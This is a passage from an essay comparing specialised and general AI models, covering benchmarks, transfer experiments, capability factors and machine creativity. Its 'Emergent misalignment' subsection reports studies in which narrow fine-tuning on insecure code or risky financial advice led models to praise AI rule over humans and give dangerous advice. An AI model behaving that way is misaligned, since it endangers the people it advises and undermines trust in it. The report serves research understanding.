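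In medicine, the leading specialised model was Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model trained further on medical questions, which had answered 86.5% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the same questions in their 2023 paper *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* GPT-4 scored about 82% with a plain prompt. The researchers then changed the prompting in three ways. For each question, a program found the most similar questions in a training set and showed them to GPT-4 as examples. Each example included reasoning that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 also answered each question several times with the options in a different order, and its most common answer counted. These changes raised the score to 90.2%.

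Nori and colleagues didn't change the model, and the same method improved its results on exams in other subjects, including law and accounting. Which of the two models scored higher therefore depended on how much effort went into the prompt. GPT-4 still used medical training questions, but these were included in the prompt instead of being used to train the model in advance. A developer who has a good set of examples can use it for either prompting or training.

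### Contest mathematics and programming

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind unofficially entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof, trained by reinforcement learning on a very large number of problems, wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

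A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both finished within the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's graders marked Gemini's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its model's.

Gemini's 2025 Olympiad result is often described as a general method overtaking a specialised one, which is broadly correct. But the problems differed from the previous year's, the models were a year newer, and nobody has published how much computation either year's models used. The distinction between specialised and general is also blurred, because AlphaGeometry 2 included a language model built on Gemini, and Google gave the 2025 version of Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems.

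OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a closer comparison, because both systems faced the same problems under the same rules. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained a version of its o1 model further on programming and added a procedure that engineers had designed by hand. This system, o1-ioi, wrote thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked them, and submitted up to 50. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. OpenAI's newer general model, o3, later scored 396 on the same problems, above the threshold for gold, with the same limit of 50 submissions but without the hand-designed procedure. OpenAI observed that o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and use it to check its faster one, the kind of check that engineers would previously have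 built in.

The main remaining difference is that o3 was trained with much more reinforcement learning. The result fits Sutton's bitter lesson well, but specialising still helped. On the contest site Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 2,214, compared with 1,673 for the ordinary o1 and 2,724 for o3. The advantage lasted until OpenAI announced o3, its next general model, about four months after the contest, and a firm might still find a lead of that length worth paying for.

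### What happens when the models are the same size

Comparisons of specialised models with the best general ones from 2026 mostly repeat the earlier pattern. For *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models they tested averaged 37.3%, and the four specialised in science averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, and the best specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%.

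All four specialised models belong to the Intern series, because few science models can read images well enough to take part. The comparison therefore tests one family of models more than it tests specialisation. Models meant for the whole of science are also hardly narrow. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from that of size or training. Most of them work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

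The astronomy results show how much this matters. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, used 204 text-only questions from the US astronomy Olympiad. A GPT-5 judge gave each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Some of the averages were:

| Model | Kind | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.71 |
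| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 0.65 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 0.12 |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.02 |

The number in most of the model names is the size in billions of parameters. AstroSage 70B did poorly compared with GPT-5.5, but it scored 0.07 points more per question than Llama 3.1 70B, a general model of the same size, or about 15 more correct answers over the whole test. This suggests the astronomy training helped, although AstroSage is a reasoning model and some of the gain may come from general reasoning training.

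The smaller AstroSage gives weaker support. Lama and colleagues credit it with a gain of 0.08 over Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored slightly below the older Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Much of its gain may therefore come from learning how to answer questions. The choice of judge also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-OSS 20B rose to 0.49 and AstroSage 70B only to 0.36, so the general model moved well ahead of a specialised one more than three times its size. Lama and colleagues conclude that the best test would be to adapt a stronger, more recent open model to astronomy. Their comparison included no such model.

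A specialised model does not always outperform a general-purpose model of the same size. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared Meta's general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text. On 1,495 multiple-choice questions about the meaning of medical terms, the general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On 2,990 questions about whether a word was jargon in its context, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%.

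The medical model's mistakes explain the second result. In 368 cases it was wrong where the general model was right, and in 367 of these it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. It was also overconfident. When Keng and Sun changed only the weight given to each of the model's internal components, the gap closed. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model's knowledge intact but made it too likely to label terms as jargon. A single pair of models cannot show how common this is.

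Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, tested three models before and after training them on a filtered collection of 5.1 billion words of German medical text. Such training can make a model forget how to follow instructions, so they then merged each trained model with its original by blending the parameters of the two. The average scores on four German medical tests were:

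| Model | Before | After training and merging |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 74.9% |

The two small models gained over 6 points each. The larger one, with 24 billion parameters, gained 3, but each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so part of that gain could be chance. When GPT-4.1-mini compared full written answers to medical questions, it rated the original version of the larger model above the specialised one. Specialisation therefore seems to have harmed the way the larger model wrote its answers more than its knowledge. Doll and colleagues suspect the merging method, which they had not tuned for a model of that size.

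Even successful specialisation could have side effects that a multiple-choice test would miss. GPT-4.1, used as a second judge, flagged mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers from the specialised Mistral 7B, compared with 12 from the original. The specialised Qwen model did not have this problem.

These studies suggest that specialised training usually adds some knowledge of a field when the starting model is small and weak, and less as the starting model improves. The large gaps all appear between models of different sizes and ages, so they do not show that breadth itself beats specialisation. The reason for the gaps may not matter to somebody choosing a model today. Developers put most of their money into general models, so the largest and newest model on offer is usually general.

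### Where specialised systems still lead

In chess the specialist's lead is enormous. In August 2025 the data-science site Kaggle held a tournament for general language models, which received each position as text and could not use a chess program. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen put its play at a rating of about 1,200, roughly that of a casual club player. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, is rated above 3,600. Under the standard formula, a player who is D rating points weaker expects to score

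1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. For a gap of 2,400 this is about one point in a million games. The ratings come from different pools of players, so the figure is only an illustration, and the language models of 2026 may well play better than o3 did. They would need to be vastly better to change the conclusion.

AlphaFold's rivals in predicting protein structure are mostly other specialised networks, so the most interesting comparison is among those. AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, predicts how proteins fold and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. For several of these combinations, it was more accurate than programs designed specifically for them. Covering more kinds of molecule helped, but AlphaFold 3 is still specialised in predicting molecular structure.

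GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that Ilan Price and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2024, learned from four decades of reconstructed global weather. It beat the leading physics-based ensemble forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 measures, and produced a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one chip. The European centre began running its own machine-learning model alongside its physics model in February 2025. The GenCast test compared a specialised model with a physical simulation, not a language model, and GenCast also depended on such simulations to reconstruct its training data. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, is a broader machine-learning model, trained on many sets of atmospheric data and then adapted to forecast air quality, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical cyclones.

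Chess positions, amino acid sequences and air pressure maps are not ordinary prose, so a model trained mainly on text has seen little that would help in these three fields. Each field also has plenty of data, because chess engines can play millions of games, biologists have deposited protein structures for decades, and weather stations record continuously. A program can also score predictions against the result of a game, a measured structure or the next day's weather.

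Exact scoring cannot be the whole explanation. Lean checks proofs exactly, but general models still overtook AlphaProof at the Olympiad. Simulation isn't enough either. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents searched for efficient ways to run 24 parts of an image-recognition network on an AI chip, using a simulator to score each attempt. The score was energy multiplied by delay, so lower was better. A single agent built on Google's general model Gemma 4 31B averaged 43.1, while DOSA, a specialised program for this kind of search, averaged 80.2. The general model may have been able to use the simulator's feedback because the task could be described in words and code.

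In chess, another possible explanation is that developers have had little reason to train general models to play. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million games that Stockfish had annotated. The model had only 270 million parameters and did not search ahead, but it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which shows that the architecture can learn chess. But Stockfish is free and runs on a phone, so a company gains very little by spending a general model's training budget on the game. If this explanation is right, some specialised models will keep their lead because nobody wants to compete with them, and that lead is poor evidence of what general models could learn.

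### Cheaper, if not better

A specialised model can be worth having even when it only equals a general one. The computation a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters it uses, so Doll and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs about a third as much per word as the 24-billion-parameter Mistral. A judge preferred the Qwen model's answers to Mistral's 9% of the time before Qwen's medical training and 31% afterwards. Qwen was still clearly worse, and it remained 6.6 points behind on the German medical tests. But German hospitals often cannot send patient data to an outside company and must run a model on their own machines, so a hospital that can afford only the smaller model would be right to specialise it.

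The case for specialised models is stronger on simple, repetitive tasks. BERT, which beat GPT-4 at sorting headlines, has at most 340 million parameters, less than a hundredth of BloombergGPT's. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Justin Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned ten small open models on 31 tasks, changing only a small set of added parameters each time. The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 by 10 points on average. Because the added parameters are so few, a single processor could hold one base model and 25 specialised versions of it. Zhao and several colleagues worked at Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning, and GPT-4 had no training on the tasks, so the comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning. The result fits Barnett's account, in which specialised models are cheap because they share a general model. Fine-tuning can improve style as well as accuracy, as in experiments with models trained on individual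 novelists' books.

The saving from using a specialised model can also disappear. The general-purpose GPT-OSS 120B is larger than the specialised AstroSage 70B, but it uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so it should need less computation to run, as long as the user has enough memory to hold it. It also scored almost twice as well on Lama and colleagues' astronomy questions. Anyone can download both models. An organisation that specialised a model to save money or protect privacy has to repeat the comparison each time a better open model appears.

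### General models that use narrow tools

A general model that can run Stockfish does not need to play chess as well as Stockfish does. Many current systems work this way, with a language model choosing the steps and narrower programs carrying out those it does badly. ChemCrow, which Andres Bran and colleagues introduced in 2023, gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools, including programs that plan how to make a molecule. Chemists rated its answers to chemistry tasks above those of GPT-4 alone. GPT-4, used as a grader, could not reliably distinguish the two, because it gave high scores to fluent answers with wrong chemistry.

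General-purpose tools such as web search help less. Han and colleagues let eleven general models search the web during the laboratory test, and ten of them could also write and run code. All eleven scored higher than they had without tools. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most, from 36.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon, which could only search, went from 54.9% to 56.1%. Across the models, tools turned 708 wrong answers into right ones and 250 right answers into wrong ones. Nearly half of these new errors arose when the models combined what the tool had found with the evidence in the question. None of the tools was specific to a science, so the test doesn't show how much a program for reading spectra, for example, would have added.

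In these systems a general model is in charge. Qi and colleagues instead had agents compete for the right to act. At each step, every agent decides whether it has something to contribute, and the willing agent with the highest bid takes the next action. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward that follows. Suppose one agent bids 2 to search for a company's accounts, and a second then bids 3 to work out the answer, which earns a reward of 10. The first agent pays 2 and receives 3, for a profit of 1, and the second pays 3 and receives 10, for a profit of 7. A useful search is therefore profitable even though it earns no reward directly. Agents also pay rent. Those that run out of money are removed and replaced with altered versions, while the richest produce variants of themselves.

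One test used questions about company finances that required four tools, such as a search of official filings and a web search. It compared a group of agents, each limited to one tool, with a single agent that had all four. After 30 training tasks, the group answered 60% of the test questions correctly, compared with 45% for the single agent. The group averaged 52.5% in a separate set of runs, so the 60% result was better than typical.

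Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four tools to the market, to see whether it would drive the specialists out. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while the groups specialising in filings and in web search each grew to between five and eight. As the agents evolved, the filings agent's instructions came to include precise checks, such as whether a figure belonged to the right fiscal year and covered the whole company. The generalist's instructions accumulated broad advice about being careful, and specialists often outbid it on the steps they knew well.

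These specialists ran on general-purpose language models. Within each test, all the agents used the same unchanged model and differed only in their instructions, tools and bids. Outside the finance test, the models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash for scientific research, Gemma 4 31B for chip design and GPT-5-mini for a problem in cloud computing. In the finance test, a stronger model might have followed the generalist's long, varied instructions without performing worse on any one step. The experiment is evidence for dividing work among agents but, like the patchwork that Tomašev and colleagues describe, it only partly supports the case for narrow AI.

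## Experiments on whether training on some tasks improves others

Transfer is how much learning some tasks helps a model with others. It largely determines whether one broad model is worth training instead of many specialized ones.

Researchers measure transfer by training a model on one set of tasks, testing it on a task they left out, and comparing its score with that of the same model without the training. If the untrained control scores 30% on the left-out task, a trained model that scores 40% shows a transfer of 10 points, and one that scores 25% shows a transfer of −5 points. Without a control, a high score might reflect only what the model already knew. Even with a control, the training may only have taught the model to format its answers properly, which raises scores on many tests but is hardly a new skill.

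### From Gato to language models

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, among hundreds of other tasks. To test transfer, the researchers left four tasks out of the training data, then gave four versions of the network a limited number of demonstrations of each task. One version had trained on all the other data, one only on tasks of the same family, and one only on text and images, while the control had no earlier training.

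The version trained on everything did best on two of the tasks, swinging a pole upright on a cart and assembling objects with a simulated robot arm, followed by the version trained on related tasks. Training on text and images alone did not help with the pole task and made performance on the assembly task worse. It did help with collecting apples in a simulated world, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural, but training on related tasks alone brought the score close to the maximum. On the Atari game Boxing, the control seemed to do better than any of the trained versions.

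Training on many tasks also made Gato worse at Atari. It beat the average human at 23 of 51 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so at 44. Gato's best result came on a task very similar to its training. It had seen a robot put red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on those 500 demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

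Training transferred more widely in language models, at least in large ones. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google grouped more than 60 language datasets by type of task, such as translation or summarising. They trained a model with 137 billion parameters to follow instructions on all but one type, then tested it on the one left out. The training improved the large model's results on most of the unfamiliar tasks, but made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at them.

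Gato had only 1.2 billion parameters, because its designers needed it to control a robot in real time. It may have been too small, and its larger versions adapted from fewer demonstrations. Another possible explanation is that language tasks share a vocabulary and a format, while Boxing and image captions have very little in common. These two experiments can't show which explanation is right.

### What training on mathematics does elsewhere

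Many recent experiments train a language model on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and then look at its other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right. The average scores were:

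| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the last "other reasoning" figure, but the four scores behind it average 51.0%.)

Imitation more than halved the model's score on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, while reinforcement learning raised the average score in every group of tasks. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested more than 20 models published by other developers.

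About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning test, ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same untrained model on ACPBench and reports a score of 54.3%. The model could probably do much of the planning before training, and in the first study it may have failed to give its answers in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the average gain in other reasoning falls from 21 points to about 9.5.

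The 2026 study used the same mathematics data for reinforcement learning on two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
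| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The same training data moved the two models in opposite directions on four of the six tests. One possible reason is that Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model without that training. Some of Qwen's gains may therefore again come from learning how to answer. Gemma also improved by only 2 points on MATH500, which left little to transfer.

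Ziheng Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies a model chooses. They had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. On one programming question, the model used three methods before training and only binary search after. Training makes some strategies more common and others rarer, including on non-mathematical questions that the model represents similarly to mathematical ones.

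Suppose a model tries strategy A 90% of the time and strategy B 10% of the time, and only B solves a certain puzzle. The model will solve the puzzle on about one attempt in ten. If training on mathematics removes B, the model will never solve it, even though it may do better on most other questions. Something like this may have happened on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%, or from 27 problems to 25. When success is rare to begin with, training can instead raise both measures. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the single-attempt success rate rose from 4% to 10%, and the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

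If reinforcement learning mostly changes which of a model's existing strategies it uses, training in one field should help most in fields the model already knows. The results in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, 2025) roughly match this prediction. The researchers trained each Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 problems from one of six fields. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a piece of code will do only after training on the same kind of problem. The researchers suggest that the models' original training included a lot of text about the first three fields, so almost any practice brings out the ability.

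On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, their 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six fields scored 39%. Three models of the same size, whose developers had concentrated on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports the idea that training often brings out ability a model already has. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Rewards for checkable answers did much less for open-ended writing. The same idea could also help explain transfer from games. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model got better at mathematics and science questions after playing noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game against itself.

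Other experiments differ on how far the benefits extend. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) reports that the gains from reinforcement learning shrink as test tasks become less like the training tasks, but stay positive. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), training on mathematics for 100 steps raised accuracy in mathematics by 1.7 points and lowered it in other areas by 0.3 points, and the gap widened with further training. Whether the effect is positive or negative can depend on the model, as it did with Qwen and Gemma, so a result from one model is weak evidence about others.

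### Agents in unfamiliar settings

Transfer is weaker when a model has to act as well as answer questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five simulated settings: an online shop, a search engine, a household, a crafting game and a grid world. Agents built on a 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 51 points in the setting where they had trained and 3.3 points in the other four. For agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model, the average gains were 41 and 3.4 points.

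Those averages are small, but some of the individual effects were large, in both directions. With the larger model, training on the search engine raised the shopping score by 18 points, because both settings reward precise searches. Training in the grid world lowered it by 18 points. The grid world lists the permitted moves at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on the list.

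The method of training also affects how well skills transfer to other tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents that had trained on household tasks succeeded at shopping tasks 30.5% of the time if they wrote out their reasoning before each action, and 1.0% if they didn't. Reasoning made much less difference to success on the household tasks, so a developer who tested only those could easily miss the poor transfer.

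A single agent could still learn all five of Xi and colleagues' settings. Training in them one after another worked about as well as training in all of them together, with only modest forgetting. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues similarly found that training on a mixture of all six fields matched or beat training on a single field. In these experiments, negative transfer occurred but could be avoided if the developer had training data for every task. The results fit Douglas and Bricken's plan for office work better than the hope that training on a few skills will improve the rest. However, the models were small by current standards, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment only the small models failed to transfer.

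### Emergent misalignment

The effects of very narrow training can also spread much further than the developer wants. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it a chosen set of questions about unrelated matters. In about 20% of its answers, it praised the idea of AI ruling humans, gave dangerous advice or was otherwise hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so insecure code alone does not explain it.

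The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 41%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined why narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment that is broad but uneven across questions. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions on the training examples and the test questions. Activity before fine-tuning also helped predict which answers would later be misaligned. A plausible reading is that the original model already represented something like a harmful adviser, and that the training examples made this character more likely to appear in many contexts.

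This is evidence that one model's behaviours share internal machinery, although a disposition spread rather than a skill. A model that learns to be careless with code may become careless about everything, but learning to write good code doesn't teach it medicine. For a firm that fine-tunes a general model to do one job, the finding is mostly a warning. Unlike a chess engine, the product is narrow only in its purpose, and the training may have changed how it behaves outside that job.

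### Whether abilities rise together

Instead of changing a model's training, researchers can compare many finished models and ask whether those that do well on one benchmark also do well on the rest. They begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that the scores in each are equally spread out. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that best separates the models, and calculate how much of the total variation it captures. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the answer is

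(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

In principal component analysis, the first component would explain 10% of the variance in standardized scores on ten uncorrelated benchmarks, and 73% if every pair had a correlation of 0.7. Psychologists identified *g* using factor analysis, a related method for separating what tests share from what is specific to each.

A single general factor accounts for much of the variation in language models' test scores. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) covered 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac's general factor had an average correlation of 0.81 with the individual tests and accounted for 66% of the variance. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. *A Neuropsychologically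 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* put the share at 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that three components explained about 97% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. The first reflected general ability, and the others emphasised reasoning and programming. Within a family of models, these measures rose predictably with training computation, but families differed in how much ability they gained from the same amount of computation. The number of factors depends on the sample. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed 29 models and found three correlated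 factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to model AI research, takes the idea one step further. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%. Epoch chooses the capability, difficulty and slope values that best fit all the known scores, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

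But the formula gives each model only one number, so the index is built on the assumption that ability has a single dimension and cannot be evidence for it. Epoch examined that assumption separately in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). A principal component analysis produced one large general component and a smaller one on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. These models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images.

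Even a very strong common factor would not show that any single model has a general ability. Suppose ten companies each sell a bundle of five separate programs, for chess, translation, weather forecasting, protein folding and navigation, and richer companies make better programs of every kind. Scores on the five tasks will be correlated across the bundles, and one factor could explain nearly all the variation. But each program can do only one task, and improving the chess program does not improve the translation program.

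Unlike these bundles, a language model is a single network, but the statistics would look much the same. Newer models tend to be built with more computation, data and money, and developers work on mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time. The factor describes differences between models, so we can't infer from it what would happen inside one model if a single skill improved.

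Transfer experiments address that question directly, and they give much less support to the idea of a single ability. If one underlying ability produced all the scores, raising it through mathematics training should also have raised Gemma's scores in science and planning, but the training lowered them. A common factor is still useful for forecasting, because a model's score on one benchmark will remain a good guide to its scores on similar ones if developers keep improving everything at once. That score is a poor guide to performance on tasks not included in the table.

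### How uneven the abilities are

METR's measure of time horizons allows a rough comparison between fields. A model's time horizon is the estimated time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the measure to nine benchmarks and found that the best models' horizons differed between benchmarks by a factor of more than 100. Their horizons were an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and programming, but only about two minutes for operating a computer through its graphical interface.

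Those figures describe the models of mid-2025, and both kinds of ability have improved since. METR also had to estimate some of the human times, and suggested that poor software tools might explain part of the low result for computer use. The gap is still too large to be explained by measurement error alone. A forecaster who assumed that the programming horizon was typical of office work would have badly overestimated the models' ability to do jobs that consist of clicking through forms.

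The contrast was even sharper on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the leading models were already very good at contest mathematics and programming, but the best model scored 0.5%, while people could solve every game. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, passes the model's moves back, and determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. The Standard harness doesn't depend on which company made the model, so ARC Prize treats its scores as the fair comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the material a model can see as it works. In a long game, this could easily determine whether the model retains a rule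 it found earlier.

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference between them does not reflect progress over time. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, but an employer would use whichever software worked best. Some apparent gaps in models' abilities may therefore be due to missing software, as METR suspected with computer use.

Scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, but they do not show why. Astra may be better at learning unfamiliar games, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar ones, which would count against it under Chollet's definition of intelligence. Testing it on another new kind of game could help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the largest gap between people and machines on a prominent benchmark mostly closed within six months, so a list of what models cannot do is a poor basis for a forecast several years ahead.

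## The claim that machines cannot be creative

Creativity has been on lists of what machines cannot do since before anyone built an electronic computer. If machines could never be creative, creativity would be a bottleneck task that neither a general system nor any number of narrow ones could remove. People who say that machines cannot be creative may mean that machines produce nothing new, or nothing new of any value. Forecasters have often added that creative jobs are therefore safe. That claim needs its own evidence, because much paid creative work, such as writing the text on a cereal box, doesn't have to be very original, and a machine could take it over without being creative.

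### Lovelace's objection and Boden's scale

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. But she also suggested that it might compose elaborate music if somebody could express the relations between sounds in a form it could work with.

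Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. If the objection is that machines never do anything really new, he wrote, then nobody can be certain that their own original work isn't just the growth of a seed their teachers planted. He answered the claim that machines never surprise us by saying that they frequently surprised him, often because he had calculated carelessly. But surprise alone is weak evidence of creativity, since a calculator can surprise anyone who is bad at arithmetic. Turing gave a better answer later in the paper, where he proposed machines that learn and remarked that their teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them. This describes language models well, since their developers choose the data and the training procedure but don't specify the individual sentences the models write.

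Critics now tend to base the objection on training data. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, describes a chatbot's output as strings of characters "statistically recombined from the input texts", and holds that the technology can only mimic those texts. As an objection to novelty, this would also rule out nearly every English novel, since novelists recombine words they have read elsewhere. To judge whether a system's output is new, we need to know which recombinations it finds and whether anyone had found them before.

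The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offered a more useful vocabulary in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new in history or new only to the person who has it, as when a pupil works out a known theorem unaided. She also distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a fresh metaphor does. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, as when a composer writes another good fugue. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new geometries.

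These can serve as a rough scale for the evidence, though a brilliant metaphor may be worth more than a dull new style. Narrow systems had reached the middle of that scale by 2016. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The move was new, surprising and valuable, and it stayed within the rules of Go.

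### How creativity became a barrier in forecasts

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne brought creativity into employment forecasts with their 2013 paper *The Future of Employment*. They named three barriers to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They expected computers to become able to do most work that did not depend heavily on these abilities.

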